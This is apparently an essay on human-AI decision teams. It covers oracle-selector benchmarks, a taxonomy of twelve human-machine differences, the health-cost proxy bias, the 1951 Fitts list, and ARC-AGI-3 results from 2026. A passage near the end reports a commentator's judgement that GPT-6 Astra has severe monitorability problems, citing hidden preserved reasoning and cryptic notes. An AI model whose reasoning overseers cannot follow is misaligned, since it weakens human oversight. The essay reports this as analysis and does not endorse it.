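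In binary classification, by contrast, a blend of two probabilities for the same case can't be closer to the truth than the better of the two. The correct answer to a yes-or-no question is always 0% or 100%, so two probabilities strictly between those values always err in the same direction. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a tumour at 60% and the AI puts it at 80%. If there is a tumour, the ideal answer is 100%, and no blend is better than the AI's 80%. If there isn't, the ideal answer is 0%, and no blend is better than the radiologist's 60%.

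Ferrario proves that a rule cannot beat the oracle selector on any dataset if its output always stays between the two probabilities and the loss never rises when more probability goes to the true class. The common measures of probabilistic accuracy satisfy this mild condition on the loss. Replacing an average with a more elaborate formula doesn't help as long as the formula's output stays between the two probabilities.

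Complementarity is still possible in binary classification by the usual standard, which only requires the team to do better overall than either member alone. Suppose two scans both show tumours. The radiologist gives them probabilities of 90% and 40%, and the AI gives 40% and 90%. If 50% is the threshold for reporting a tumour, each is right on one scan. Averaging their probabilities gives 65% for each scan, so the team is right on both. Its average squared error is about 0.12, against 0.185 for either member alone. The oracle selector would use the 90% both times and have an error of 0.01, so the team beats both members but not the selector. Routing can also meet the usual standard, because each member is wrong on some cases where the other is right.

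With three or more labels, the result depends on how the answers are scored. Ferrario extends the theorem to this setting for cross-entropy, a loss that depends only on the probability given to the true class. In the earlier example where the radiologist favoured pneumonia and the AI a tumour, averaging made fluid on the lung the most likely diagnosis but left its probability at 45%. If the patient has fluid on the lung, averaging doesn't improve cross-entropy, because the probability of the true class hasn't changed. It does improve the error rate, because both members' first choices were wrong and the team's is right. By that measure, averaging beats the oracle selector on this case and produces a collaborative gain.

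To beat the oracle selector on yes-or-no questions, a team has to give an answer more extreme than either member's. Ferrario suggests averaging the logarithms of the two odds and then multiplying the result by a number greater than 1. If the radiologist and the AI both say 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, averaging alone leaves the answer at 80%, but a multiplier of 2 gives odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%. Probability theory gives the same answer when the two have independent evidence and a tumour was as likely as not beforehand, because two independent reasons to suspect a tumour are stronger than one.

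But the two may be relying on the same misleading shadow in the image, in which case going to 94% adds confidence without new evidence. In Ferrario's simulations, datasets where the amplified answer more often beat both inputs tended to show an overall gain, but a few confident mistakes could cancel that gain because cross-entropy penalizes them very heavily.

### Which benchmark to use

Ferrario considers both benchmarks legitimate and recommends the stricter one where errors on individual cases matter, as in medical diagnosis or court decisions. The example of the 100 scans supports this recommendation. The radiologist and the AI together got 80 right, and the oracle selector would have got 90. The team was better than the AI alone, but for at least 10 patients it gave a wrong answer when one of its members had the right one. The usual criterion does not reveal those cases, and a hospital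 should want to know about them.

The objection to using an oracle selector as a benchmark is that no hospital can install one. The usual benchmark, the stronger member working alone, also depends on knowing the true answers, as Ferrario and colleagues object, but a hospital can use that member in practice. For example, the hospital can look at past results, conclude that the AI is the stronger member, and use the AI alone for future cases.

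A working rule can fall far short of the ceiling set by perfect choosing. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, perfect choosing would have added 8.9 percentage points to the AI's accuracy, but the rule they tested added only 0.4. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports a similar ceiling for 89 pitches in management. A pair of fine-tuned language models judged 56 correctly, and perfect choosing between the models and a majority vote of 48 experts would have raised this to 69. The paper calls the difference a retrospective bound and notes that it does not provide a usable routing rule.

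Part of such a ceiling may come from luck. Suppose the practice replaced its radiologist with a coin. The AI would still get 75 of the 100 scans right, and the coin would be right on about half of the other 25, so the oracle selector would score about 87 or 88. No router could achieve that gain, because nothing about a scan indicates when the coin will be right. People who guess on hard questions raise the ceiling in the same way. A team can therefore score below the oracle selector without having wasted anything its members knew.

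The stricter benchmark would also exclude pure across-instance complementarity by definition. A practice that sent every scan to whichever party would label it correctly would get 90 right instead of 75, yet its gain under that benchmark would be zero. The usual benchmark is therefore the right one for deciding whether to keep both the radiologist and the AI, and the oracle selector is more useful as a ceiling on what better routing could add. In the 25-case example, the AI alone makes 13 errors, the team makes 9 and the oracle selector makes 5. The team is worth using because it makes fewer errors than the AI alone, but choosing better between the two answers could not by itself bring the errors below 5.

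## Twelve differences between human and machine decision-making

Routing and averaging can help a team only where the human's and the AI's answers differ. Rastogi and colleagues collected twelve possible reasons for such disagreement in what they call a taxonomy of human and ML strengths and weaknesses. The name doesn't fit all twelve, because several are only differences, which may help a team, harm it or have no effect.

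### Method, scope and notation

Rastogi and colleagues compiled the list without new experiments, by synthesising earlier reviews from psychology, machine learning and human-computer interaction, including a 2017 review by Lake and colleagues of human abilities that machines had not yet matched. They also drew on management research that compared people and machines on speed, replicability and interpretability, and on a study of how teachers and tutoring software can support each other in the classroom.

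They then arranged the differences by the steps of a decision: defining the task, taking in information, processing it and producing an output. They acknowledge that this computational description leaves out much of how people decide. The 2022 version had eleven entries, and the 2023 version added one on the actions available to each side. Ferrario still described the taxonomy by its four steps in 2026.

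The taxonomy covers only decisions that rest entirely on a prediction, such as whether a scan shows diabetic eye disease or whether a borrower will default. Some decisions fit this description only with an extra assumption. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied software that US health systems use to choose patients for a programme that provides dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Ideally the programme would take the patients who would benefit most, but finding them means estimating how much it would change each patient's health. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so they only have to predict need. If that assumption is wrong, even a perfect prediction of need will direct some of the help to patients who would benefit less than others. The 2022 version of the taxonomy also excludes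 sequences of decisions and decisions with large side effects on others.

A decision-maker receives a case *X*, perceives it as *s*(*X*) and takes an action *a* from the set *A* of available actions, which leads to an outcome *O*(*X*, *a*). A policy π is a rule for turning cases into actions, and Π is the set of policies the decision-maker could use. *D* is past experience, *F* is again the evaluation function, and OPT is the process of picking a policy. The subscripts *h* and *m* mark the human's and the machine's versions.

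| Step | Difference | What differs | Notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task definition | Objective | What each side tries to achieve | *F*ₕ ≠ *F*ₘ |
| | Misaligned construct of interest | What each side takes the outcome to be | *O*ₕ(*X*, *a*) ≠ *O*ₘ(*X*, *a*) |
| Input | Access to different information | The evidence about the case | *X*ₕ ≠ *X*ₘ |
| | Nature of past experiences | What each side has learned from | *D*ₕ ≠ *D*ₘ |
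| Internal processing | Models of the world | The policies each side could use | Πₕ ≠ Πₘ |
| | Input processing and perception | How each side reads the same evidence | *s*ₕ ≠ *s*ₘ, πₕ ≠ πₘ |
| | Choosing among models of the world | How each side settles on a policy | OPTₕ ≠ OPTₘ |
| Output | Available actions | What each side can do | *A*ₕ ≠ *A*ₘ |
| | Explaining the decision | The reasons each side can give | None |
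| | Uncertainty communication | How each side reports doubt | None |
| | Output consistency | Whether the same case always gets the same answer | None |
| | Time efficiency | How many decisions each side can make | None |

The sign ≠ means only that the human and the machine differ, not that either is better. A difference is a strength only if it leads to better decisions, by the team's own measure, in at least some cases.

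### What counts as a good decision

Most machine learning models minimise a single quantity, such as the average error of their predictions. People usually care about several things at once, some of which are hard to express in a formula. Rastogi and colleagues give the example of a banker who considers the risk of default but also wants to maintain a relationship with the client and follow the bank's lending practices.

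Suppose a long-standing client asks for a loan on which the bank will earn $1,000 if the client repays and lose $10,000 if the client defaults. With a 12% risk of default, the bank can expect to lose $320, so a model that maximises profit on loans refuses the loan. The banker approves it, because a refusal would drive the client away and cost the bank $500 in other business. The banker's decision is $320 worse than the model's if the bank judges the team by profit on loans, but $180 better if it judges the team by total profit.

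The banker and the model agree about the risk in both situations, and only the way the bank measures success has changed. A different objective is therefore a strength only if the team's overall goal, *F*, includes what the banker cares about. It can also be a bias. When Rastogi and colleagues simulate a human with a different objective, they use people's tendency to overweight small probabilities, which few banks would want in their lending decisions.

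A relationship with a client can also be evidence, and Trönnberg and Hemlin (2014) treat it that way in *Lending decision making in banks*, the source of the banker example. They asked 88 loan officers at four Swedish banks about their decisions on commercial loans. The officers had more difficulty with decisions that involved "soft" information, such as client relationships, than with decisions that involved "hard" information, such as financial figures. Unlike wanting to keep a client, knowing the client well might improve a prediction of default, which would help even a bank whose only goal is profit on loans.

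The banker and the model at least agree on what a default is. In other tasks, the model predicts a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people really want to know. Researchers call the thing people want to know the construct, which explains the awkward name of this entry, "misaligned construct of interest". Tools that assess defendants, for example, predict whether someone will be arrested again, although not every crime leads to an arrest. The 2022 version writes the machine's training label as

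$$Y_M = Y + \epsilon(X)$$

where *Y* is the true label and ε is an error that can depend on the case. If the error is larger for one group of people than for another, more data will not remove it, because the model will learn the error along with everything else.

The software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used predicted health-care costs as a proxy for health needs. Sick patients tend to cost more, but Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they have less access to care. The software therefore gave them lower scores than equally ill White patients. At the 97th percentile of the score, where enrolment in the programme became automatic, Black patients had on average 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that closing this gap in health would raise the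 Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The same score was close to unbiased as a prediction of cost. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. A hospital that checked the software only against cost, the label it was trained to predict, would have found little wrong.

The choice of label can also reverse a comparison between two decision-makers. Obermeyer and colleagues trained one new model to predict cost and another to predict how many chronic conditions would flare up. The patients the cost model ranked in the top 3% accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the other model's top 3%. The cost model looks better by that measure, but its top group was 14.1% Black, while the other model's was 26.7% Black. A doctor who picked sicker patients over more expensive ones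 would also look less accurate if the hospital used cost as the label. Any test of complementarity therefore assumes that the label measures the right construct.

This difference should favour doctors, who have a better intuitive understanding of patients' health outcomes, according to the 2022 version of the taxonomy. But the evidence from the hospital is discouraging. Doctors saw the scores and decided whether to enrol patients below the automatic threshold, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled in the programme were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of the score would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance, while picking those with the most predicted illnesses within each band would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who could enrol, so these figures are not a clean test of the doctors' judgment. Still, the hospital could have corrected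 much more of the bias by changing the label than it did by having doctors review the scores.

### Evidence and experience

The simplest reason for a human and a machine to disagree is that they have different evidence about the case, as when a doctor can see the patient and the software cannot. The machine can also have the better evidence. Hemmer and colleagues mention driver-assistance systems, whose laser sensors measure distances the driver can only estimate.

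Having relevant evidence that the other side lacks is a strength for either the human or the AI. The 2022 version shows that if one side has all the relevant evidence and uses it perfectly, the best weighting gives that side full weight in every case.

Extra evidence does not help a person who misreads it. *Making Sense of Soft Information Interpretation*, a study of loan officers at a large credit union, describes two conflicting lines of research on soft information about borrowers. In one, this information improves lending decisions. In the other, behavioural biases keep people from interpreting non-numerical information properly, so their decisions get worse. For example, a banker's view of a familiar client may reflect early signs of trouble the banker has noticed, or only that the banker likes the client.

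It can also be hard to say whether someone has a piece of evidence. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment with teams of child-protection workers who decide which reports about families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could consult an algorithm's score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later be removed to foster care. The algorithm used past child-welfare records that the workers could already read. Giving the teams the score still improved children's wellbeing, and the paper identifies help with parsing information as a key mechanism. The algorithm helped by condensing a long file into one number, so its advantage belongs under processing or speed rather than access to evidence.

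Humans and machines also differ in their experience. A model may have learned from the past decisions of thousands of people, but it has only the same fixed set of recorded details for each decision. A person usually learns from their own cases and those of a few colleagues, but can also draw on a lifetime outside the task. For example, a credit model may have data on far more bankruptcies than any banker will see, but a banker may know that the town's largest employer is about to close and remember what happened to local shops the last time a factory shut.

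The machine's experience is therefore more useful for cases that resemble many past ones, including conditions so rare that a single practitioner rarely sees them. Human experience is more useful when something outside the usual record matters. Researchers can test the effect of different evidence by hiding a data field from either the human or the machine, but they cannot similarly hide part of a banker's past experience. Rastogi and colleagues note that it is difficult even to specify what information people draw on from experience.

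### Turning evidence into a prediction

Two decision-makers with the same evidence and experience can still reach different answers because they are capable of different policies. Every policy available to a linear model of house prices adds a fixed amount for each extra bathroom, so the model can't represent a tenth bathroom that adds almost nothing, however many sales it learns from. Someone who understands why buyers want bathrooms can guess that the tenth adds almost nothing without having seen such a house sold.

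Rastogi and colleagues, drawing on a review by Lake and colleagues that predates large language models, say that people have causal theories of the physical and social world, which let them learn from one or two examples. Machine learning models typically need large samples, and they become less accurate under distribution shift, when new cases differ systematically from the training data. Neural networks have the same problem, although they can represent much more complicated policies than linear models can. A person's causal theory is an advantage when data are scarce or circumstances have changed, provided the theory is right.

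The 2022 version describes a study in which child-welfare workers reduced racial disparities by overriding some of an algorithm's recommendations. The workers thought about what might have caused the patterns they observed, while the model used only statistical associations. The workers also had information the model lacked, so the study does not show how much of the improvement came from causal reasoning.

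Two decision-makers capable of the same policies may also choose among them differently. Engineers usually train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters in the direction that reduces the loss, which can take an enormous amount of computation. People often settle on a heuristic, a quick rule of thumb such as refusing a loan to anyone who has missed a payment in the past year. The economist Herbert Simon used the term "satisficing" for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one.

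A heuristic can do better or worse than an optimised model, and Rastogi and colleagues suggest that simple strategies may have the advantage when the task is highly uncertain. With only thirty past loans to learn from, for example, a flexible model may fit coincidences, such as three borrowers with the same postcode who all defaulted. The missed-payment rule ignores postcodes, so it can't make that mistake. With thirty thousand loans, such coincidences mostly average out, and the model can find real patterns that the rule misses.

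The mathematics in the 2022 version captures only half of this. It represents satisficing as a gap δ between the two expected losses:

$$L_M = L_H - \delta, \qquad \delta > 0$$

Because δ is always positive, the machine always has the lower expected loss. The formula therefore excludes the cases where the heuristic does better, even though the paper's text describes them.

The remaining difference in processing is how humans and machines perceive the same evidence, and it combines three different things. The simplest is capacity. People are worse than machines at distinguishing numbers that are close together, so a doctor may treat test results of 3.51 and 3.5 as identical, which makes *s*ₕ(3.51) equal to *s*ₕ(3.5). A program can treat them differently, which helps if the difference predicts something about the patient. If the difference only reflects the test's imprecision, the doctor loses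 nothing by ignoring it, and a model that reacts to it may do worse.

Human and machine perception also have biases, which can be useful to a team when they point in opposite directions. If a radiologist underestimates the risk of cancer in young patients and the software overestimates it, averaging their probabilities will cancel part of both errors. But if the software learned from the same radiologist's labels, it will probably share the bias, and averaging won't remove it.

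The third part is the human tendency to perceive causes where a model detects only statistical patterns. Rastogi and colleagues call this a double-edged sword. Suppose a hospital uses portable scanners only for patients too ill to leave their beds. A model trained there might learn to associate portable scans with serious illness. At a clinic where every patient gets a portable scan, the model would overestimate everyone's risk, whereas a radiologist who understands why the pattern existed would disregard it. But looking for causes can also mislead the radiologist. If two patients on a new drug develop a shadow on the lung, the radiologist may blame the drug and start to see its effects in other scans. A model with data on ten thousand patients who took the drug would be better able to show that the two cases were a coincidence.

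### Actions, reasons, doubt, consistency and speed

The difference that Rastogi and colleagues added in 2023 is in the actions available to humans and machines. In a classroom, tutoring software can give every struggling student a hint when they need it. A teacher has little time for each student but can encourage them, or teach earlier material that the software doesn't cover. Each can therefore help some students whom the other can't.

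Child-welfare hotlines are a case closer to prediction. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), an ethnographic study in Wisconsin, describes how a risk algorithm helps call screeners decide whether to investigate an allegation of abuse. Such a model may be able to recommend only "investigate" or "don't investigate", based on the information available at the time. Rastogi and colleagues point out that a human screener can also phone other people involved in the case. If the facts so far put the risk to a child at 50%, both of the model's options are unattractive. A call to the child's school might change that estimate to 10% or 90%, and either result would make the decision much easier.

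Having more actions is normally an advantage, although a call takes time and a screener who phones everyone will fall behind. The entry fits poorly with the rest of Rastogi and colleagues' framework because "investigate" and "telephone the school" have no weighted average. The call also changes the evidence, so the screener makes a sequence of decisions, which the 2022 version explicitly excluded. The entry is still worth including because it describes something people in these jobs do all the time.

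People are generally better than machines at giving reasons that other people find meaningful. A banker might tell an applicant that the loan would have gone through with two more years of steady income. Like good human explanations tend to do, this compares what happened with what could have happened and picks one cause out of many. It may also be untrue. Psychologists have found that the reasons people give don't always match how they reached a decision. An analyst can trace the exact computation that led to a machine learning model's output. This trace is a fairly clear explanation for a linear model with five inputs, but for a deep neural network it is a very long list of multiplications that would mean little to the applicant.

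Humans are better at making a decision understandable, and machines are better at keeping a faithful record of how it was made. Neither strength makes the original prediction more accurate. An explanation can improve a team's performance if one member uses it to judge or correct the other's answer. It can also be valuable in itself if *F* rewards understandable decisions, as it might for a bank that must give applicants a reason. In the 2022 version's setting, where the human never sees the machine's output, only the second benefit is possible.

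The ability to communicate uncertainty also matters mainly because of how the rest of the team uses it. Engineers have many methods for attaching a probability to a model's answer. The entropy of the predicted probabilities summarizes the model's uncertainty, and is highest when all the labels are equally likely and 0 when the model puts 100% on one of them. Some methods also separate aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that no information could remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. A blurred scan causes epistemic uncertainty, because a sharper scan would reduce it. The distinction is useful to a team because a second opinion can help with missing knowledge but not with randomness.

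People often give only a decision, without a probability. When they do express doubt, they use different scales, so one doctor's "probably" may mean 60% and another's 90%. Rastogi and colleagues note that people and machines are both often badly calibrated. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested how much a team gains when the AI's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using several AIs that were all right 66% of the time. They differed in AUC, which here is the chance that the AI was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. People who worked with the higher-AUC systems were more likely to beat both their own unaided score and the AI's. When AUC was 0.1 higher, their gain over the better of those two scores was about 2 percentage points larger. Since the AIs were equally accurate, the benefit came from people judging better when to follow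 them.

Consistency is one of the few differences that clearly favour machines. A consistent decision-maker always gives the same answer to the same case. People often don't, because the time of day or the weather can affect their judgment, and researchers have found such inconsistency in medicine, clinical psychology and finance. Standard machine learning models always return the same output for the same input. Rastogi and colleagues exclude models that randomise their answers, an exception that matters more now that many language models do so.

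The 2022 version works out what this inconsistency does to the best weights. It assumes that random noise with a variance of σ² is added to the human's answer. Suppose the human has all the relevant evidence and would, averaged over many attempts, give exactly the right probability. The machine has less evidence, and its answer is off by *d*. For this situation, the paper's formula for the best human weight reduces to

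$$w^{*} = \frac{d^2}{d^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Suppose the evidence supports a 60% chance of a tumour. The radiologist's estimates scatter around 60% with a variance of 0.04, so they typically miss by about 20 percentage points. The software, which lacks the patient's history, always gives 40%. The best weight for the radiologist's estimate in a combined average is then 0.04 / 0.08, or 0.5. Measured against 60%, the radiologist and the software each have an average squared error of 0.04, while the equal-weight average has an error of 0.02. The average is more accurate because the software's constant estimate reduces the scatter, even though the software has no information that the radiologist lacks.

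When *d* is much larger, the formula gives nearly all the weight to the radiologist, because a consistent answer is of little use if it is far from the truth. The health-care software that scored Black patients too low would have made the same error every time it ran.

Machines can also make decisions faster than humans, and human experts usually have little time to spare. *F* can include a penalty for time, and experts can use the time saved to make other decisions more accurately, though speed alone does not make any single answer more accurate. A radiologist with three hours for 100 scans has less than two minutes for each. If software reports 60 of them, the radiologist has four and a half minutes for each of the others. Whether the team then performs better depends on how well the software handles its 60 scans and whether the extra minutes help the radiologist find anything more.

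### Comparison with information and capability asymmetry

Hemmer and colleagues reduce the sources of complementarity to two asymmetries. An information asymmetry exists when the human and the AI have different evidence, and a capability asymmetry exists when they process the same evidence with different skill. This division comes from a simple model in which a decision-maker receives an input, processes it and produces an output.

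Hemmer and colleagues cite the taxonomy, and much of it fits their two categories. The table below groups the twelve differences by what they affect. This grouping helps separate differences that can improve a prediction directly from those that help only under some other condition.

| What the difference affects | Entries in the taxonomy | When it helps the team | In the two-way split |
|---|---|---|---|
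| The standard of success | Objective, construct | The team's goal includes what only one side pursues or measures | No place |
| The evidence | Access to information | One side has relevant evidence that the other lacks, and uses it well | Information asymmetry |
| The quality of the prediction | Past experience, models of the world, perception, choice of model, consistency | The two sides make different errors | Mostly capability asymmetry |
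| The use of the prediction | Available actions, explanation, uncertainty, speed | Someone acts on it, or the goal rewards it | Speed counts as a capability; the others have no clear place |

The two-way split is easy to test. A researcher can give the human and the AI identical evidence, and if their errors still differ, the cause is capability. A human advantage that disappears when the AI also gets the patient's history came from information. Hemmer and colleagues used this approach in an experiment that gave people a photograph of each house and withheld it from the AI.

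The twelve entries are much harder to tell apart. When a radiologist finds a tumour that the software missed, the reason could be past experience, a better theory of how tumours grow or sharper perception of the image, and each of these influences the others. The same problem appears in the 2022 version, where Rastogi and colleagues describe the result of an experiment that gave the human and the machine different information as complementarity in "input processing and perception", although the taxonomy has a separate entry for access to information.

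Even with only two categories, it can be unclear where experience belongs. Hemmer and colleagues list lifelong human experience under capability, but when they discuss trade-offs, they describe the cases in the AI's training set as information that only the AI can access. Rastogi and colleagues put both kinds of experience under input. Neither placement is wrong, because what someone learns as information has become skill by the time they use it. But two studies could give the same gain different names.

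Hemmer and colleagues also consider how the two asymmetries can work against each other, which is easy to miss when differences are listed separately. A radiologist may have more information about a patient than the AI does, but the AI may still make the better diagnosis because it evaluates its information more thoroughly. They also warn, drawing on research on human teams, that people with different backgrounds can solve problems more creatively, but difficulty in communicating may outweigh this benefit. A radiologist and an AI that differ in many ways therefore won't necessarily make a good team.

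The two-way split leaves out disagreement about the goal. It assumes that every case has one correct answer, which both members are trying to find. By that standard, the banker who approves a risky loan to keep a client is either wrong or right by luck. The health-care software is a more serious omission. Its fault lay in the decision to predict costs. The software had detailed insurance data and predicted costs accurately, so a search for missing information or weak processing would not have found the fault. The taxonomy has an entry for this mistake, and the entry points to training the software on a different label, the remedy that worked best in Obermeyer and colleagues' tests.

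## How lists of human and machine strengths have aged

A more powerful model trained on the same label would make the same error as the health-care software, because the error came from what the health systems chose to predict. Most entries in the taxonomy are less durable, because they compare human skills with machine skills, and machine skills change quickly. An earlier list, from air traffic control, is now 75 years old.

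### The Fitts list

In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) advised a US board on which jobs people should keep as it planned new navigation equipment. They listed six abilities in which people surpassed the machines of the day and five in which machines surpassed people.

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
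|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Reacting fast and applying great force with precision |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Judgement | |

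Most of the machine column still holds, but the human column has aged badly. Fitts and his colleagues wrote that nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively, that is, form general rules from particular cases. Machine learning models now do this when they learn from past scans or loans. Fitts and his colleagues did warn that no one could foresee what future machines would do, and by 1962 Fitts had come to see making such a list as a trap.

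Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, reject such lists altogether. "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". Such a list encourages engineers to move a task from one column to the other as if nothing else would change. Dekker and Woods argue that automation transforms the work that remains, so people have to adapt their skills and routines. They would ask how to make people and machines work together rather than who does what.

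The 1951 report gives an example of such a side effect. Air traffic centres had installed new boards for tracking flights, and at most of them the controller's assistant could no longer see what the controller was doing. The assistants therefore learned little on the job, and the authorities thought they might have to open special schools for controllers. Comparing the skills of people and equipment would not have revealed this problem.

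Defenders of the list reply that its critics overlook the rest of the report. Fitts and colleagues warned that pilots who rely on an autopilot may lose their skill at flying by hand. They also thought people made poor monitors because long inactivity leaves them bored and inattentive. They suggested that machines should generally monitor people. The list also describes fairly well what engineers later did when they automated routine work and left diagnosis and planning to people. An engineer who wants people and machines to work well together still has to decide whether to automate a particular task.

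This defence works better for the report than for the list. The report's warnings about boredom and lost skill apply directly to a radiologist who spends the day checking software output, but several of the strengths the list assigns to humans no longer distinguish them from machines.

Later work on allocating tasks has moved towards Dekker and Woods's position. In a 2019 review, Roth and colleagues treat allocation as a search through trade-offs between alternative designs. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) draws on that review and adds job design and trust to the factors designers should consider. Rastogi and colleagues cite the same review for the allocation strategies that their two metrics help distinguish.

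### Learning quickly in a new situation

Rastogi and colleagues wrote mainly about supervised predictors, models that learn from labelled examples to make one kind of prediction. The software that predicted patients' costs is one example, and the taxonomy still describes such models as well as it did in 2023. It fits large language models less well and agents worst. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as opening web pages, and receives the result of each before choosing the next.

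The entry most likely to be outdated concerns models of the world. People had an advantage there because they could learn from one or two examples and adapt when circumstances changed. Rastogi and colleagues also listed common sense as a human strength that machine learning models lacked.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests much of this directly. It consists of 135 small games on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out how to win by trying things. The games involve no language or cultural knowledge and assume only basic common sense, for example that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals.

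Finishing a level does not earn full marks, because the benchmark also measures how efficiently the player learned. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score for a completed level as

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is the human baseline, roughly the median among the testers who finished the level. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level. Later levels count for more, and the opening level of a five-level game carries only a fifteenth of the weight.

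At release, the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A model could get about 0.4% by finishing only the first level of every game, using four times as many actions as the baseline. Within eight months, the leading score was 100%.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
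| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's results table lists the 100% from November, along with 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

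In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

The way models play has changed too. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* traced most failures to models that correctly noticed a local effect, such as a key that rotates an object, but built a wrong theory of the game around it. By September, GPT-6 Astra was writing down the rules of each game in a compact notation. When the testers let it run code, it also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. Forming a causal theory from a few observations and testing it is very close to what Rastogi and colleagues described as the human advantage.

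The claim that people can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game means only that at least two of roughly ten testers finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten testers finished one of the 25 public games, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Adding up its table gives 145 finishes in 342 attempts, or 42%. On the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, about 75% of individual participants solved each task, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The individual rate is the relevant one for a team with one person, and by that measure people were well ahead in March but far from perfect.

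The games also have deterministic rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, as ARC Prize acknowledges. ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence against the claim that machines need thousands of examples to learn something new, but much weaker evidence about whether an AI would foresee, as a local banker might, how a factory closure will affect nearby shops.

### Consistency, reasons and cost

Consistency was one of the clearest machine advantages, but many language models lack it. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same patient's notes can therefore produce different diagnoses. Rastogi and colleagues remark that a threshold can make a randomised model consistent. This is simple for a classifier, which can report a tumour whenever the probability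 of one is above 50%. It is harder for a model that writes several paragraphs of reasoning before its diagnosis, because the random choices affect the reasoning as well as the final label.

Still, machine inconsistency is easier to reduce than human inconsistency. If the random scatter in an estimate has a variance of σ², the average of *k* independent runs has a variance of σ²/*k*. Averaging twenty runs would reduce the variance of 0.04 in the earlier radiologist example to 0.002. Xu and colleagues used the same idea when they took a vote over 20 responses from GPT-5-mini. A radiologist can't give twenty independent readings of the same scan in an afternoon, because they will remember the earlier ones. However, repeated runs don't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

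A language model can give a loan applicant reasons as fluent as a banker's, so people have lost much of their advantage in making a decision understandable. Machines have also lost an advantage, because nobody can read the full trace of a large language model's computation. In practice, people rely on the reasoning that the model writes out, which is itself generated output. This reasoning may describe how the model reached its answer, or it may be a plausible story, a weakness that psychologists also found in human explanations.

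In the adapted setup of ARC-AGI-3, the testers could not see the reasoning that the system preserved between requests. The notes they could see included lines such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which mean little to anyone who hasn't learned the notation. A commentary on the model's release, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, describes "severe problems with monitorability" (how well people can follow what a model is doing). This is a commentator's judgement rather than a measurement, but a doctor checking an AI's diagnosis would have the same difficulty if its reasoning were hidden or cryptic.

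Machines are still fast, but a fast answer is no longer always cheap. GPT-6 Astra's run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses, which comes to about $30 per finished game even if people finish only 42% of their attempts. This human cost advantage may not last either. On ARC-AGI-1, the oldest version of the benchmark, the cost per task fell about 390-fold in a year, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*.

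### From missing abilities to missing permissions

The child-welfare screener could phone a school, which the risk model could not do. Models can now take many more actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model as the state of the art in using computers and web browsers, and such an agent can look up a record, write an email or place an order. An agency could build a system that does much more than recommend "investigate" or "don't investigate", but it would have to decide whether the software may open a family's records and contact a school on the agency's behalf. That decision depends more on law and trust than on the software's ability.

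Access to evidence has changed in a similar way. Rastogi and colleagues attributed the doctor's advantage partly to the difficulty of turning a patient's appearance into data. That difficulty is greatest for models that accept only a fixed set of fields. A model that accepts photographs and speech can use some of the same evidence as the doctor, if someone supplies it.

In *It's just a model*, a software developer reports that when GPT-6 Astra couldn't handle a problem, it generally lacked context and agency, not raw ability. This is one person's impression from a couple of problems, but it fits what one would expect if skill has improved faster than access.

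### Differences of skill and differences of arrangement

The twelve entries differ in what would have to change for the difference between human and machine to disappear. Some depend on the state of AI. Others depend on how the team is arranged, meaning who sees what, who may act and whose goal counts.

| The difference depends on | Entries | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The state of AI | Models of the world, perception, choice of model, consistency, uncertainty communication, speed | A better or cheaper model |
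| The arrangement | Objective, construct, access to information, available actions | A decision about goals, labels, data or permissions |
| Both | Past experience, explanation | A better model, together with access to past records or to the model's reasoning |

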